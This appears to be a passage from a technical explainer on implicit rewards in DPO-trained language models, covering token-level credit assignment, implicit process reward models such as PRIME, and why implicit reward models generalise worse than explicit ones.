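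A further problem arises when a user or a search engine responds unpredictably between two actions. The log-ratio then contains the expected value of the next state rather than the value of the state that actually follows, so the values don't cancel exactly over one conversation and the total depends partly on chance. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses log-ratios as rewards for an agent's steps, and shows that its training objective is a Bradley-Terry model with a reward for each step. But the proof defines the step rewards as the log-ratios, so it doesn't show that they are a shaped version of the task's reward.

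Even an exactly optimal model does not determine the original token rewards. A reward of 1 for "No", 1 for "7" and $-1$ for "9" gives every reply in the example the same total as before, so the judges' answers and all the log-ratios are unchanged. The formula also cannot show that a model has learned the reward the judges had in mind, because even a model never trained on comparisons is optimal for some token reward.

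### Looking for credit in a summary

To see whether real DPO models assign credit sensibly, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on the Reddit summaries. One post was about a job applicant who asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. The researchers changed a correct summary so that the offer was $250,000 for a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the two false details, although the judges in the training data had only compared whole summaries. The researchers inspected a few examples by eye and did not measure how often the log-ratios reveal errors.

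Rafailov and colleagues also tested beam search, which extends several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable. If the trained model is exactly optimal, the log-probability of a partial reply combines the reward so far, the reference model's probabilities and the value of what may follow, so searching for probable text also searches for high penalised reward. With five beams, the win rate on 256 test posts, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. They interpret this as over-optimisation, in which the search finds replies whose learned reward is too high.

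### Process rewards without process labels

A *process reward* scores each step of a solution to a math problem, which usually requires labels for the steps. Developers can estimate these labels by completing the solution many times from each step, but *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) reports that this takes about ten times as many samples as generating whole solutions.

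*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids this by training a model on whole solutions and using its log-ratios as step scores. If the only reward comes at the end, the log-ratio of any earlier step is the change in soft value, or how much the step raises or lowers the chance of success. The researchers trained the scorer on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, then had it choose the best of several new solutions. It did better than a baseline that used estimated step labels, with less than 1/38 of the data. Adding step labels to its training did not improve it further.

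Two of the other results are harder to reconcile with the derivation. Leaving out the reference model did not reduce accuracy on the models and tasks tested, although in theory the total would then also include $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and favour replies with high probability under the reference model. The scorers were also poor at solving problems. Only the version trained with KTO produced improved solutions, and it was the worst at scoring. At an exact optimum, the same probabilities would give both the right scores and the best policy.

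One of the paper's training methods uses single solutions labeled right or wrong instead of comparisons between solutions. It worked best when the researchers combined its scores with a vote among the solutions, but the equivalence theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose 80% of the reference model's solutions to an easy problem are correct. The trained model can raise their combined probability to at most 100%, a factor of 1.25. If they all get the same score and $\beta = 1$, that score is at most $\log 1.25 = 0.22$, which the logistic rule converts to at most a 56% chance of being correct. Training on comparisons doesn't have this limit because it uses only the differences between scores.

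A model can also be good at selecting whole solutions without scoring steps accurately, because shaping cancels in the total. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested an implicit process reward model on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in maths solutions. Its F1 score was low both when each step's score included all the earlier steps (23.8 out of 100) and when it included only the step itself (25.4). Scoring only the step itself measures more directly where a solution goes wrong, because a score that includes earlier steps also depends on how promising the solution was before that step.

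### PRIME

PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, uses implicit process rewards during reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's description of the resulting model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, explains the procedure. The policy and the reward model start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy writes solutions, and a checker marks the final answers right or wrong. The reward model trains on these marks, and then the policy trains on both the marks and the reward model's token-level rewards.

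The Decoder's *AI learns math better with new approach* reports that the average score on several maths tests rose from 32.2% to 48.9%, compared with 43.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was built from the same base model. Cui and colleagues report an average gain of 15.1% over the fine-tuned starting model, and say they used a tenth of the Qwen model's training data.

Most of that improvement could come from the checker, since reinforcement learning can work with marks on the final answers alone. Comparing PRIME with training on only those marks isolates the effect of the token rewards. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples and performed 6.9% better in this comparison.

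Shaping could plausibly explain the faster learning. The sum of exact log-ratios from a given token to the end of the solution equals the remaining reward minus the value of the text so far. Reinforcement-learning algorithms often subtract an estimate of this value to reduce noise, and here the token rewards already include that estimate. But shaping does not change which policy is best, so it can explain the 6.9% only if training on the marks alone had not yet reached its best result. The token rewards may also help for some unrelated reason. Training with the same total spread randomly over each solution's tokens would help separate these explanations.

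PRIME's rewards are approximate. Cui and colleagues consider it essential to keep updating the reward model, because the policy's solutions gradually become unlike those the reward model was trained on. An exact log-ratio would be correct on any solution and need no updates.

Errors in the log-ratios may not cancel the way the true values do. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over 300 tokens, more than the whole reward for the correct answer about 91. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes PURE, a method that addresses this problem for process rewards in general. PURE gives every step up to the worst one the worst step's score and gives later steps zero, instead of summing the scores. A model then can't make up for a bad step by adding steps that the reward model overrates.

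*EP-GRPO* (2026) avoids the need for a separate reward model by using the log-ratio of the policy being trained. On its own this signal is circular because, by the argument above, a policy rewarded with its own log-ratios under a matching KL penalty is already optimal. EP-GRPO therefore gets its information about the task from whether the whole reply did better or worse than the others in its group, and interprets each log-ratio accordingly.

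### Why the scores generalise poorly

A developer who wants a score for whole replies can also train an *explicit* reward model, which adds a layer to the language model that turns its internal representation of the reply into a number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit models from the same six language models on the same comparisons. They measured how often each ranked a new pair of replies correctly:

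| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same replies, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did worse when the meaning was familiar but the wording was not, and as well or better when the subject was new. Razin and colleagues do not explain the reversal on maths and code, and leave open whether implicit models consistently do better in some cases.

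Wording had its most extreme effect in a small controlled experiment. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and in the training data four replies that agreed were labeled as preferred to four that disagreed. Both kinds of model learned to rank these replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

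Suppose, for example, that judges prefer the one-token reply "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the model's output layer, which stores a separate set of weights for each token. Training changes the weights for "Yes" and "No", but the log-ratios for "Sure" and "Nope" remain equal, so the implicit model cannot rank one above the other. An explicit model can rank them correctly if its internal representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token replies with fixed internal representations. For longer replies, they show that raising the score of one reply can lower the score of a paraphrase. When they trained the whole model in experiments, they found the same pattern.

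An earlier explanation was that an implicit model has to learn to write good replies, which can be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this on routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet never wrote a correct one. The score depends on a ratio of probabilities, so raising a correct route's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million is enough to give it a clearly positive score. This may also explain why the models that were best at scoring in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* were not the best at solving problems.

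Shaping cannot explain the errors in these tests, because over a whole reply it subtracts only the prompt's value, which is the same for both replies in a pair and cannot change their order. The errors are also consistent with the equivalence theorem, which establishes which rewards a log-ratio can represent but not which one a model will learn from limited data.

### What this costs in training

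Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had found a somewhat different pattern. On new examples from the training dataset, explicit and implicit models were about equally accurate. On other datasets, mostly chat and summaries, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. Razin and colleagues may have found different results on unfamiliar data because they moved from chat to maths and code, a much larger change of subject.

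Lin and colleagues also tested whether the gap affects later training. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then had either an explicit or an implicit reward model label its new replies for two more rounds of DPO. On AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, the first round raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. The next two rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's, a gain about a quarter as large.

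These tests score whole replies, and scores for single tokens may be less reliable. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that inferring each token's contribution from one final outcome gives a noisy signal, and proposes rewards for whole turns. Summing the log-ratios within a turn keeps the theoretical guarantee because the intermediate value terms cancel.

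*Se-DPO* (2026) measured how token-level signals change during DPO training. The tokens with the largest log-ratios early in training only partly overlapped with those at the end. In a separate run, the researchers trained a model to assign a credit weight to each token. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there late in training, compared with 20% expected by chance. Token weights taken from the early checkpoint would therefore emphasise mostly different tokens from weights taken at the end.
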